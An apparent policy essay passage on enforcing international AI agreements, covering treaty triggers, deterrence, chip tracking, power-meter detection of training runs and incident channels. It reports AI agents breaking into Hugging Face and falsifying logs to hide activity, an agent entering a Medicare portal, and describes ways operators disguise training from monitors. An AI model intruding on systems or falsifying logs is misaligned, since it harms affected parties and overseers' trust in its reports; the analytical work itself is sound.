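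The results depend heavily on the assumption that members make independent errors, which Aambø calls highly unlikely. Allies influence one another and share intelligence. If all four relied on the same report, they would all vote the same way, and every voting rule would give an 80% chance of retaliation after an attack and a 10% chance without one. Unanimity would then produce a thousand times as many mistaken retaliations as the table shows.

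Aambø also assumes that members vote honestly, based on their intelligence and their willingness to retaliate. In the EU and the Security Council, some members had strong reasons to protect the accused. If one of the four members in the example always votes no, a unanimity rule never leads to retaliation, while a rule requiring two votes still leads to retaliation after 90% of attacks. Letting any single member trigger the response, as the snapback does, makes it even harder for a friend of the accused to block retaliation, but it also allows one mistaken or hostile accuser to trigger it. In the example, at least one of the four would vote to retaliate in about a third of the cases where nobody had attacked.

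## What current AI proposals would do about a suspected violation

The main proposals for international control of advanced AI fix in advance a few responses to a suspected violation, mostly early and mild ones. A government may have to halt a project at home or let inspectors into a building, while sanctions, sabotage and military force remain optional.

### A precise limit with an optional response

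The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could well cause human extinction, has drafted a full agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work toward *artificial superintelligence*, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Waiting to see whether a system fits that definition would be unsafe, so the agreement would limit the steps that might lead to such a system.

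The most important limit applies to *training runs*, the computations that adjust an AI model's parameters to give it its abilities. The agreement bans new runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². The upper limit is low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times that many operations, respectively.

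Under Article II, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." Officials therefore don't have to establish what a run's owner hopes to build, which the size of the run doesn't reveal. The presumption should help them make findings faster, because under the treaties and laws in the previous section, officials did so fastest when the trigger left little to interpret. It also treats a company that miscounted its operations the same as one that is secretly racing toward superintelligence.

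The steps that follow a suspicion differ greatly in how much they leave to judgment:

| Step in the agreement | Evidence required | Who decides | Response | Is it obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party discovers a run above the limit | The discovery itself | That party | Report the run and halt it | Yes |
| Challenge inspection | "Credible information" | The United States and China together | Access to the site within 24 hours | Yes, once both agree |
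| Penalty for a violation | No standard given | The United States and China together | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, a call for sanctions | No |
| Protective action | "Credible evidence" | Each party for itself | Sabotage, seizure of chips, military force | No |

The duty to halt a run comes closest to an automatic response. The run can resume only if the agreement's technical agency approves. The clause has no geographic limit, so a literal reading would oblige China to halt a run in the United States. That would contradict the wording that makes force optional, so the clause presumably covers only runs on a country's own territory.

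New runs that need approval depend on a default, as the Iran snapback did. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing, so it can't start if either side does nothing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the opposite default. Under that draft, a new international agency has 30 days to respond to a proposed run, and its silence counts as approval. The agency can extend this deadline as often as it likes if it gives notice.

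### Who decides that a violation has occurred

MIRI's agreement gives the main decisions to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Both must agree to any active decision, including an order for a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site. If the site is in one of those two countries, that country must consent to its own inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this clause, a challenge inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

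A party that suspects another can also ask it for an explanation. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. If the answer isn't good enough, the matter can go to the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they use force, but the Council has no deadline.

A ruling seems likely to count as an active decision, in which case the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. EU ministers, by contrast, couldn't vote on their own country's deficit.

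The draft treaty removes this obstacle by letting its council take most decisions by majority, without a veto. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so eight members could vote to send inspectors to a Chinese or American site over that government's objection. Persuading either government to join on those terms would be harder. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to sign only agreements that suit their own security and economic interests.

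Article XII of the agreement lets a party act without any ruling. If there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to, a party "may" take "necessary and proportionate" action to prevent it, even if the target hasn't signed the agreement. Except in emergencies, the party must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Article XII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* has almost the same wording.

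Neither text defines credible evidence or attaches a probability to it. The acting party must publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies its targets and sets conditions for stopping. It doesn't have to publish its evidence, so other governments may have no way to tell a careful finding from a pretext.

The same standard also has to cover very different violations. A banned training run needs thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. But Article XII also applies to forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a new approach to AI. They want to restrict research because better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a run that is just over the ban today would fit under the 10²² approval line in a little over four years. The research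 ban protects the training limit, but evidence of forbidden research is much harder to find.

Work can also be spread over several countries. A company in one might employ someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The agreement makes each of the three governments responsible for stopping its own part. This resembles the proposals to punish states for failing to police their networks, and it reduces the risk of misidentifying the culprit because investigators don't have to decide which government was behind the project.

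### What permission changes

Scher and colleagues wrote the right to use force into the agreement because they consider deterrence essential to it and think clarity makes deterrence work better. But because the agreement says "may", a potential violator knows only that others are allowed to stop it and must still guess whether they would.

The permission could make a defender more willing to punish a suspected violation, because parties promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation and not to retaliate. In the earlier example with a single alarm, fear of retaliation raised the confidence a defender needed before punishing from 50% to about 86%. A defender that fully trusted the promise would again need only 50%. If it thought the promise had an even chance of failing, it would need about 78%. States outside the agreement haven't made this promise, so a party that acts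 against one of them gets no such reassurance.

The other change has the opposite effect, because the Executive Council reviews every protective action and can penalize a party whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. In the same example without replies, an expected penalty of 0.5 for each wrongful action would raise the confidence required to act from 50% to 67%. Since the United States and China could apparently block penalties against themselves, the review would mostly restrain other parties. The text leaves open whether an action counts as "necessary" if the evidence looked strong at the time but later turned out to be false.

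The agreement relies less on commitment than the threats in earlier sections do, because a protective action is supposed to stop a project that is still under way. The action is therefore useful to carry out, as well as to threaten beforehand. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 units if a rival finishes a project, and can certainly stop the project with an action that does the government 10 units of harm. It will act if it thinks the probability that the rival has such a project is above 10%. A government that expects to lose only 12 units will wait until it is about 83% sure.

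Frightened governments therefore don't need a rule to make them act, though they may need one to stop them from attacking an ordinary data center on weak evidence. Governments that are no longer afraid would need a rule to make them act, but Article XII leaves them free to do nothing. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

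### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, describes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed, and a state that expects this has little reason to try. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They thought the major powers were already more or less in this position, and wanted to make it more stable.

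MAIM gives each rival almost full discretion, despite the word "assured" in its name. Each relies on its own intelligence, decides for itself whether there has been a violation, and chooses its own response, from covert interference to an open attack. It has no obligation to respond at all. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a country retaliates for a nuclear attack that it knows has happened. Under MAIM, a country has to sabotage a rival's project before the project succeeds, when there is less evidence of a violation.

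Aambø's condition for coalitions, *R* ≥ *B* / (*B* + *C*), gives the reliability (*R*) that the threat needs in order to deter. Suppose a state would gain 50 (*B*) by completing its project and lose the 10 (*C*) it had spent if rivals stopped it. The threat deters only if rivals would stop at least 83% of such projects. If they detected 90% of projects and stopped 80% of those, they would stop 72% overall, and the state would go ahead. Sanctions that added 40 to the state's loss whenever its project was stopped would lower the requirement to 50%. Any sabotage of states that had not attempted such a project would raise the requirement again, because holding back would then be less safe.

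Several critics doubted that rivals could know when to act. David Abecassis of MIRI, who later helped write the draft agreement, argued in 2025 that MAIM needed clearer red lines that rivals could observe earlier. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, objected that states wouldn't know where the line was or when someone had crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in the AI Frontiers article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips and data centers are only a rough guide to progress, because better algorithms can achieve the same results with less computing power. A state that monitors them may miss a breakthrough or mistake an ordinary expansion for a bid for dominance.

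Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025, arguing that deterrence can work without a perfectly sharp line or a complete view of the other side, and that rivals can learn a good deal about each other's projects through espionage. Hendrycks and his co-authors worried most about handing AI research over to AI systems, which could then improve their successors very quickly. But a company can do this gradually, so two governments with the same intelligence reports could still disagree about whether it had gone too far.

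Unclear red lines are a more serious objection to a binding rule than to MAIM as it stands, because a rule needs a written trigger and case-by-case judgment doesn't. The critics are in effect asking for such a trigger. MIRI's training limit is an example of one, although MIRI doesn't attach a mandatory response to it.

The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja makes sense for governments that keep their discretion, but it leaves MAIM with the usual weakness of discretion, which is that a state can go ahead in the hope that its rivals will still be arguing about the evidence when it finishes. As with the secret line in the earlier example, doubt about where the red line is deters only if the punishment is severe. Sabotage that would destroy years of work might keep states well away from the doubtful range. But a state already in that range might as well finish if it expects to lose only a few months.

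### Graded responses

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, has proposed graded responses instead of a fixed red line. This would suit a technology that advances gradually. Governments wouldn't have to agree on exactly when a project became intolerable, and a violator couldn't count on being completely safe just below a single threshold.

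A scale of responses could rise with the danger of the suspected activity or with the strength of the evidence. The two conflict when a government has weak evidence of a very dangerous activity. Suppose one unconfirmed report describes a secret project close to superintelligence. The government would choose its strongest response if the scale were based on danger, but would ask questions or seek an inspection if it were based on evidence.

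Evidence is the safer basis for any response that can't be undone. Scaling responses to the evidence would also make the milder ones easier to automate, because after a false alarm an honest state would only have to give an explanation or accept a visit. MIRI's agreement already has a sequence of this kind, from a request for clarification through sanctions to force. A party can stop at any point, and in an emergency it can skip straight to force.

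### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments have agreed to far less than any of these proposals would require. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI. China confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

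The announcement set no AI limits that either country could violate and no penalty for an incident. The channel is only for telling the other side that something has gone wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either government should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But the public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

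The US and Chinese governments haven't publicly defined an incident either. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more alerts than Chan's and produce them earlier, before anyone knew how much damage the agent would do.

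A warning could help with the problem officials faced in Solar Sunrise. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, pointed out that if an AI agent from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it's unclear how the first government would show that this wasn't a deliberate attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so a warning would be useful evidence of an accident only if governments gave warnings more often after accidents than after attacks.

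Suppose half of 100 such intrusions are accidents. The responsible government sends a warning after 40 of the 50 accidents, and a false one after 15 of the 50 deliberate attacks. Receiving a warning then lowers the probability that an intrusion was deliberate from 50% to 27%, while the absence of a warning raises it to 78%.

That is a danger for a government that stays silent because it doesn't know what its own companies' systems have done. On 11–13 July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese government network, Washington could have spent a week unable to warn or reassure anyone. Triolo told VOA that both countries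 would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

Neither government seems close to accepting enforceable limits. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and didn't want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

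Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to an earlier Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

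The clearest result officials described from Shenzhen concerned military decisions. Bessent said on 20 November that both presidents had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Other governments therefore have only Bessent's account of the promise.

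If both countries keep to the understanding Bessent described, neither can build a machine that launches a major attack by itself when it detects a suspected violation. They could still have a system like the Soviet Perimeter, which left the launch to an official in a bunker, or order a commander to strike whenever certain evidence appeared. The understanding doesn't cover sanctions or a cutoff of chip exports, which a government could make automatic without involving its armed forces.

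## How a trigger for suspected AI violations could be built

An automatic response needs a trigger that officials can check. In nuclear arms control, they could rely on physical measurements, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. A trigger for an AI agreement must therefore rely on things people can count, measure or witness, such as chips, electricity and the work of researchers, even though these are only indirect evidence of danger.

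### Finding the chips

An agreement could begin with a register of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key companies in the supply chain register their factories with a central verifier. There are few such companies, since TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore expect that officials could track new chips from the factory to the data center.

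Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

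A chip register shows who owns each chip but not how it is used. If a chip is missing, the owner may be hiding it in a secret cluster, or may have resold it, scrapped it or miscounted. No international register exists yet, so nobody has measured how often an honest owner's records would fail to match it.

Satellites can search for the buildings instead, and they work best on large sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a small building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

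A government could break a strict limit at a site so small that satellites would probably miss it. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 of them would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. A thousand would need a month, and a hundred would need less than ten months.

Images also leave doubt about the sites they do reveal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, and acknowledges that images can't show the chips inside a building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that even after analyzing a data center perfectly, Epoch AI may not know who is using it, because AI companies rent computing power, sometimes under secret deals. A defender could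 therefore blame the owner for a tenant's project. Clymer's results measure how well a program finds data centers, most of which are legal, so they don't provide an error rate for violations.

Utility records are similarly ambiguous, because a data center's steady demand for 10 megawatts resembles that of a smelter, a paper mill, a large hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine.

### Telling training from other work

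Once officials know where the chips are, they can measure electricity use in more detail to find out what the chips are doing. When many chips train a model together, they compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. *Inference*, the use of a finished model to answer requests, usually has no such rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a program that looks for this rhythm in readings from a power meter outside the operator's control and can follow it as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

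Both figures come from simulated data centers, and the false-alarm rate applies to a real data center only if its honest work resembles the simulated honest work. With a 1% false-alarm rate and 288 five-minute periods in a day, a verifier who acted on each alarm separately would wrongly accuse an honest data center about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the readings. Their combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work.

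They also tried eight ways of hiding a training run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid many runs from the program. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87% of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, a model trained this way needed 93% more computation to learn the same amount.

Legitimate activity can produce the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention, as examples, servers that only process users' prompts, large batches of test questions, and the chips' own power controls. A verifier could keep a list of known rhythms to ignore at each site, but an operator that knew the list could adjust its training to match one of them.

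A probe closer to the chip can pick up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. They told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Their inference samples were all prompt processing, one of the activities that could cause a false alarm on a whole-building meter. A probe might therefore clear some operators whom the meter had wrongly flagged.

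This result was measured, but only on one chip in a laboratory. Someone would also need physical access to install and guard the probes. The hardest disguise to detect hid small, brief updates to a model among long stretches of inference. A detector with no prior exposure to this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp raised that to at least 98% by adding a rule aimed at the brief updates, but an operator might invent another disguise.

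Chips can also report their own power use, temperature and activity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2026 study by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that used such reports to identify workloads with an average accuracy of 98.2%, though accuracy fell to 42.6% for the most effective disguise. But software under the operator's control reads these measurements, so a cheating operator could invent the reports or replay old ones from permitted work, and the measured accuracy would then no longer apply.

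### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors can count chips, look for hidden rooms and rerun a declared computation to check that it gives the same result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adapting methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, including cameras that reveal tampering and checks on a building's design. It notes that some of the methods for finding undeclared sites would be less effective for data centers that are underwater or otherwise well hidden.

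An honest company may refuse an inspection to protect trade secrets or a military customer's data. If refusal is the trigger, the agreement has to give such a company a way to prove its innocence without revealing everything. No international AI agreement has sent inspectors anywhere yet, so there is no data on how often they would be wrong.

Informants may be the best source on forbidden research, which can leave little trace in electricity use. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let international officials interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so such oversight would be feasible, though intrusive.

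A whistleblower may misunderstand a permitted project, hold a grudge or be working for a rival government. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project or changed careers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check on research and ranks them by an informal assessment of their costs and benefits. No one has measured how often AI whistleblowers raise false alarms, and a laboratory test could hardly do so.

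### One alarm or two

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In an invented example, an agreement checks each of its ten member states every quarter, with a 1% chance of a violation at each check. The test detects 95% of violations and raises a false alarm in 2% of checks of complying states.

In an average year, the 40 checks produce 0.38 correct alarms and 0.79 false ones. After a single alarm, the probability that the state is guilty is only about 32%. The agreement could instead require alarms from two instruments, each with these error rates. The table shows the results for two cases, one in which the instruments make independent errors and one in which some of their false alarms have a common cause that always sets off both.

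| Trigger | False triggers per year | Probability of guilt | *a* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.79 | 32% | 0.93 |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 0.016 | 96% | 0.90 |
| Two alarms, 5% of false alarms shared | 0.054 | 87% | 0.90 |
| Two alarms, half of false alarms shared | 0.40 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Two alarms, all false alarms shared | 0.79 | 31% | 0.88 |

If the errors are independent, the second alarm is well worth requiring. False triggers would occur about once in 63 years instead of once in 15 months. The agreement would miss about one violation in 10 instead of one in 20, so a guilty state's risk of punishment would still exceed an innocent state's by almost as much.

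Shared errors remove most of this benefit, as they do when allies all vote based on the same report. For instance, a large batch of test questions might set off both a building's power meter and a second meter at the substation. If half of each instrument's false alarms have a common cause, a double alarm is more likely to be wrong than right. If all of them have a common cause, requiring the second alarm doesn't protect the innocent and still lets some violators escape.

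The last column barely changes because an innocent state's risk at any one check is never more than 2%. The main reason to require two alarms is therefore to protect innocent states, and a government that cared only about deterrence would have little reason to look for shared errors.

The parties would also need a long time to learn from experience whether the two instruments tend to give false alarms together. With independent errors, two false alarms would coincide once in 2,500 checks on honest states, or once in 63 years in this example. The parties would have to test both instruments at many data centers whose work they already knew before attaching any penalty to the result. They could also choose instruments that fail for different reasons, such as a power meter and an inspector's count of the chips.

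Requiring two alarms also lets a violator escape detection by fooling only one instrument. Suppose a disguise reduces one instrument's detection rate from 95% to 48%, the low end of the range for Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case. The two-alarm requirement would then catch only 46% of violations.

Successful deterrence would also make an alarm weaker evidence of a violation, as in the earlier examples. If the agreement deterred nine out of ten violations, the probability of guilt would fall to about 5% after one alarm and about 69% after two independent alarms.

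### What each response does to an innocent state

How much evidence a trigger should require depends on the response it sets off, because responses differ in how much they would harm an innocent state and in whether they are reversible.

| Response | Can it be undone? | What an innocent state loses |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and a request to explain | There is little to undo | Staff time, and some reputation if the suspicion leaks |
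| Inspection on demand | Inspectors can leave but can't forget what they saw | Commercial or military secrets |
| Temporary halt to a training run | Mostly, if the operator has saved the run | Days of computing time |
| Loss of chip supply | Deliveries can resume, but the delay remains | Months of work, and perhaps customers |
| Sanctions | Governments can lift them, but may not want to | Trade and jobs |
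| Force | No | Lives and equipment, with a risk of war |

A short halt can be easier to reverse than an inspection, although it sounds harsher. If 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, stopping them for three days costs $1.44 million. The accuser could repay that, but no payment could undo the leak if a rival's inspector memorized a company's design. This is a reason to start with a power meter or another instrument that reveals little, and to send people inside only if doubt remains.

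In the invented example, a false alarm every 15 months would be a minor nuisance if it only led to a request for an explanation, but it would wreck the agreement if it cut off an innocent state's chips. Two alarms with independent errors might justify a chip cutoff. They would be a poor basis for an automatic military strike, because the 96% figure depends on assumptions about independence and how often violations occur that nobody could verify quickly.

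### Circuit-breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates automatic responses from those that someone must authorize. It covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and divides them into accidents and cases in which a system deliberately resists control.

For accidents he recommends *circuit-breakers*, which officials set up in advance to work automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. If AI agents start triggering one another too fast for people to follow, a circuit-breaker can interrupt them while someone investigates.

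Gruetzemacher instead recommends deliberate escalation against an AI system that resists control, with officials approving each step and keeping it in place until they verify that the threat is gone. He also sorts responses into three classes, from measures within one data center to emergency shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure. He thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the most severe class because a false alarm would do so much damage, though he allows exceptions with extreme thresholds.

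Gruetzemacher's framework treats an AI system as the adversary, so it needs some adjustment for a dispute between states. An accidental chain reaction among AI agents may end once someone disconnects them, but a government with a secret project can move it, hide it better or retaliate. The framework also largely leaves out detection and verification, which a state accused of a violation will dispute.

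The division is still useful for choosing which steps to automate. An alarm could trigger an automatic halt at a monitored data center, which would end after, say, seven days unless inspectors found something more. This would work like a circuit-breaker, because the operator could then resume without asking a hostile council for permission. Sanctions and force would be treated as escalation, with a named authority responsible for each decision.

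Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to *fail safe*, meaning that the system disconnects if the mechanism itself is compromised. In an agreement between rivals, a saboteur could then easily stop someone else's data center by compromising its circuit-breaker. A fault in one licensing server could also shut down chips in every member state at once. The parties would need a quick manual override that records who used it.

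### Do mild automatic steps deter anyone?

One objection to automating only the mild steps is that they won't deter a determined violator. Suppose a government would gain 50 from a secret project and lose 5 from an inspection. If a single alarm triggers an inspection, automatic inspections reduce the expected gain from cheating by less than 5, so on their own they deter almost no violations.

Automatic inspections can make later punishment more likely, though. Suppose other governments could impose sanctions that would inflict a loss of 100 on a violator. After one alarm, they are only 32% sure of a violation and impose sanctions one time in five. The threat then adds about 19 to the violator's expected loss from cheating, and it goes ahead with the project. If an automatic inspection provides an independent second test and confirms the alarm, the other governments will be 96% sure. They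 would then need to impose sanctions only about half the time to deter the project.

This also gives officials some of the benefit of waiting for better evidence without letting them postpone the investigation forever. But it doesn't guarantee a response. Even a perfect inspection may not deter a violator that expects a delay like the six years before the UN sanctions on Iran returned.

A temporary halt is a stronger measure than it looks because it harms the guilty much more than the innocent. An honest operator loses a few days, while a violator may lose the whole project if inspectors discover a banned run. If officials stopped 95% of banned runs before they finished, a project worth 50 if completed would be worth only 2.5 on average, even without later punishment.

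An automatic halt works only on chips that officials can stop. It has no effect on an undeclared cluster that nobody has found, and it can't stop research that people do in their heads. For those violations, an agreement has to rely on inspections and on punishments that governments may be reluctant to impose.

Automatic halts could also reward false accusations if one company's report were enough to stop a competitor's training run. To discourage this, the agreement could accept only alarms from jointly owned instruments, limit the number of halts at each site, or penalize accusers for repeated mistakes. Operators might also avoid useful work, such as large batches of safety tests, if it often set off the alarm.

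On balance, there is a good case for automating notification, inspection and short halts at declared sites, provided the halts expire. These steps produce evidence, do limited harm when triggered by mistake and can stop a violation that is still under way. The case for automatically cutting off chip supply is weaker and depends on error rates that nobody has yet measured in a working data center.

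### An AI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

Chip counts and power readings can't establish whether anyone meant to break a rule. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government was told on 10 September, more than ten weeks later. If an agreement made unauthorized access to government systems a trigger, its parties would have to decide whose conduct to judge in a case like this and whether intent matters.

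The three candidates are the agent, the company and the company's home government. Gruetzemacher's distinction depends on the agent, because a system that resists control needs different containment from one that enters a website by mistake. The agent's aims matter much less for retaliation. An agent might break in deliberately although nobody at the company wanted it to, and the US government might know nothing about the agent or the company. Punishing the United States as though it had ordered an attack would then misidentify the culprit, even if investigators had traced the agent correctly.

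Requiring proof of intent would protect governments and companies from punishment for accidents. But intent is usually harder to prove than access, so the requirement would slow the finding down and give a real attacker an easy excuse. If the trigger ignored intent, a careful company would sometimes be punished for an accident it couldn't have prevented, but it would also have a strong reason to prevent the accidents it could.

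The evidence a trigger requires can differ by response. Stopping the agent, preserving its logs and warning the victim are worthwhile regardless of intent, so a trigger for these steps needs only evidence of access. A fine for the company could depend on whether it had taken reasonable precautions. Sanctions against a state should require evidence that its government ordered the intrusion, knowingly allowed it or refused to help investigate. That evidence will often come from the government's behavior after the intrusion is discovered.

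A missed reporting deadline is an attractive trigger because officials can judge it without determining anyone's intent, but it matters when the count starts. A deadline of 30 days from the intrusion would have passed well before the Australian government heard about the June incident. Counting from discovery would be fairer to a company that hadn't noticed the intrusion, but it would reward companies for not looking. The company's own records might also be the only evidence of when it found out. An agreement could count from discovery and separately require companies to monitor their agents.

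Companies also need an incentive to report. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that someone else will uncover an intrusion by its agent, and the penalty for concealment is 100. Its expected penalty for hiding the intrusion is then 40, so it will report if the penalty for a disclosed accident is 30, but not if it is 50. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar provision for research, which requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries that scientists make by accident. If reporting such a discovery led to the same punishment as pursuing it on purpose, few scientists would use the channel, and officials would lose one of their best ways to tell an accident from a violation.
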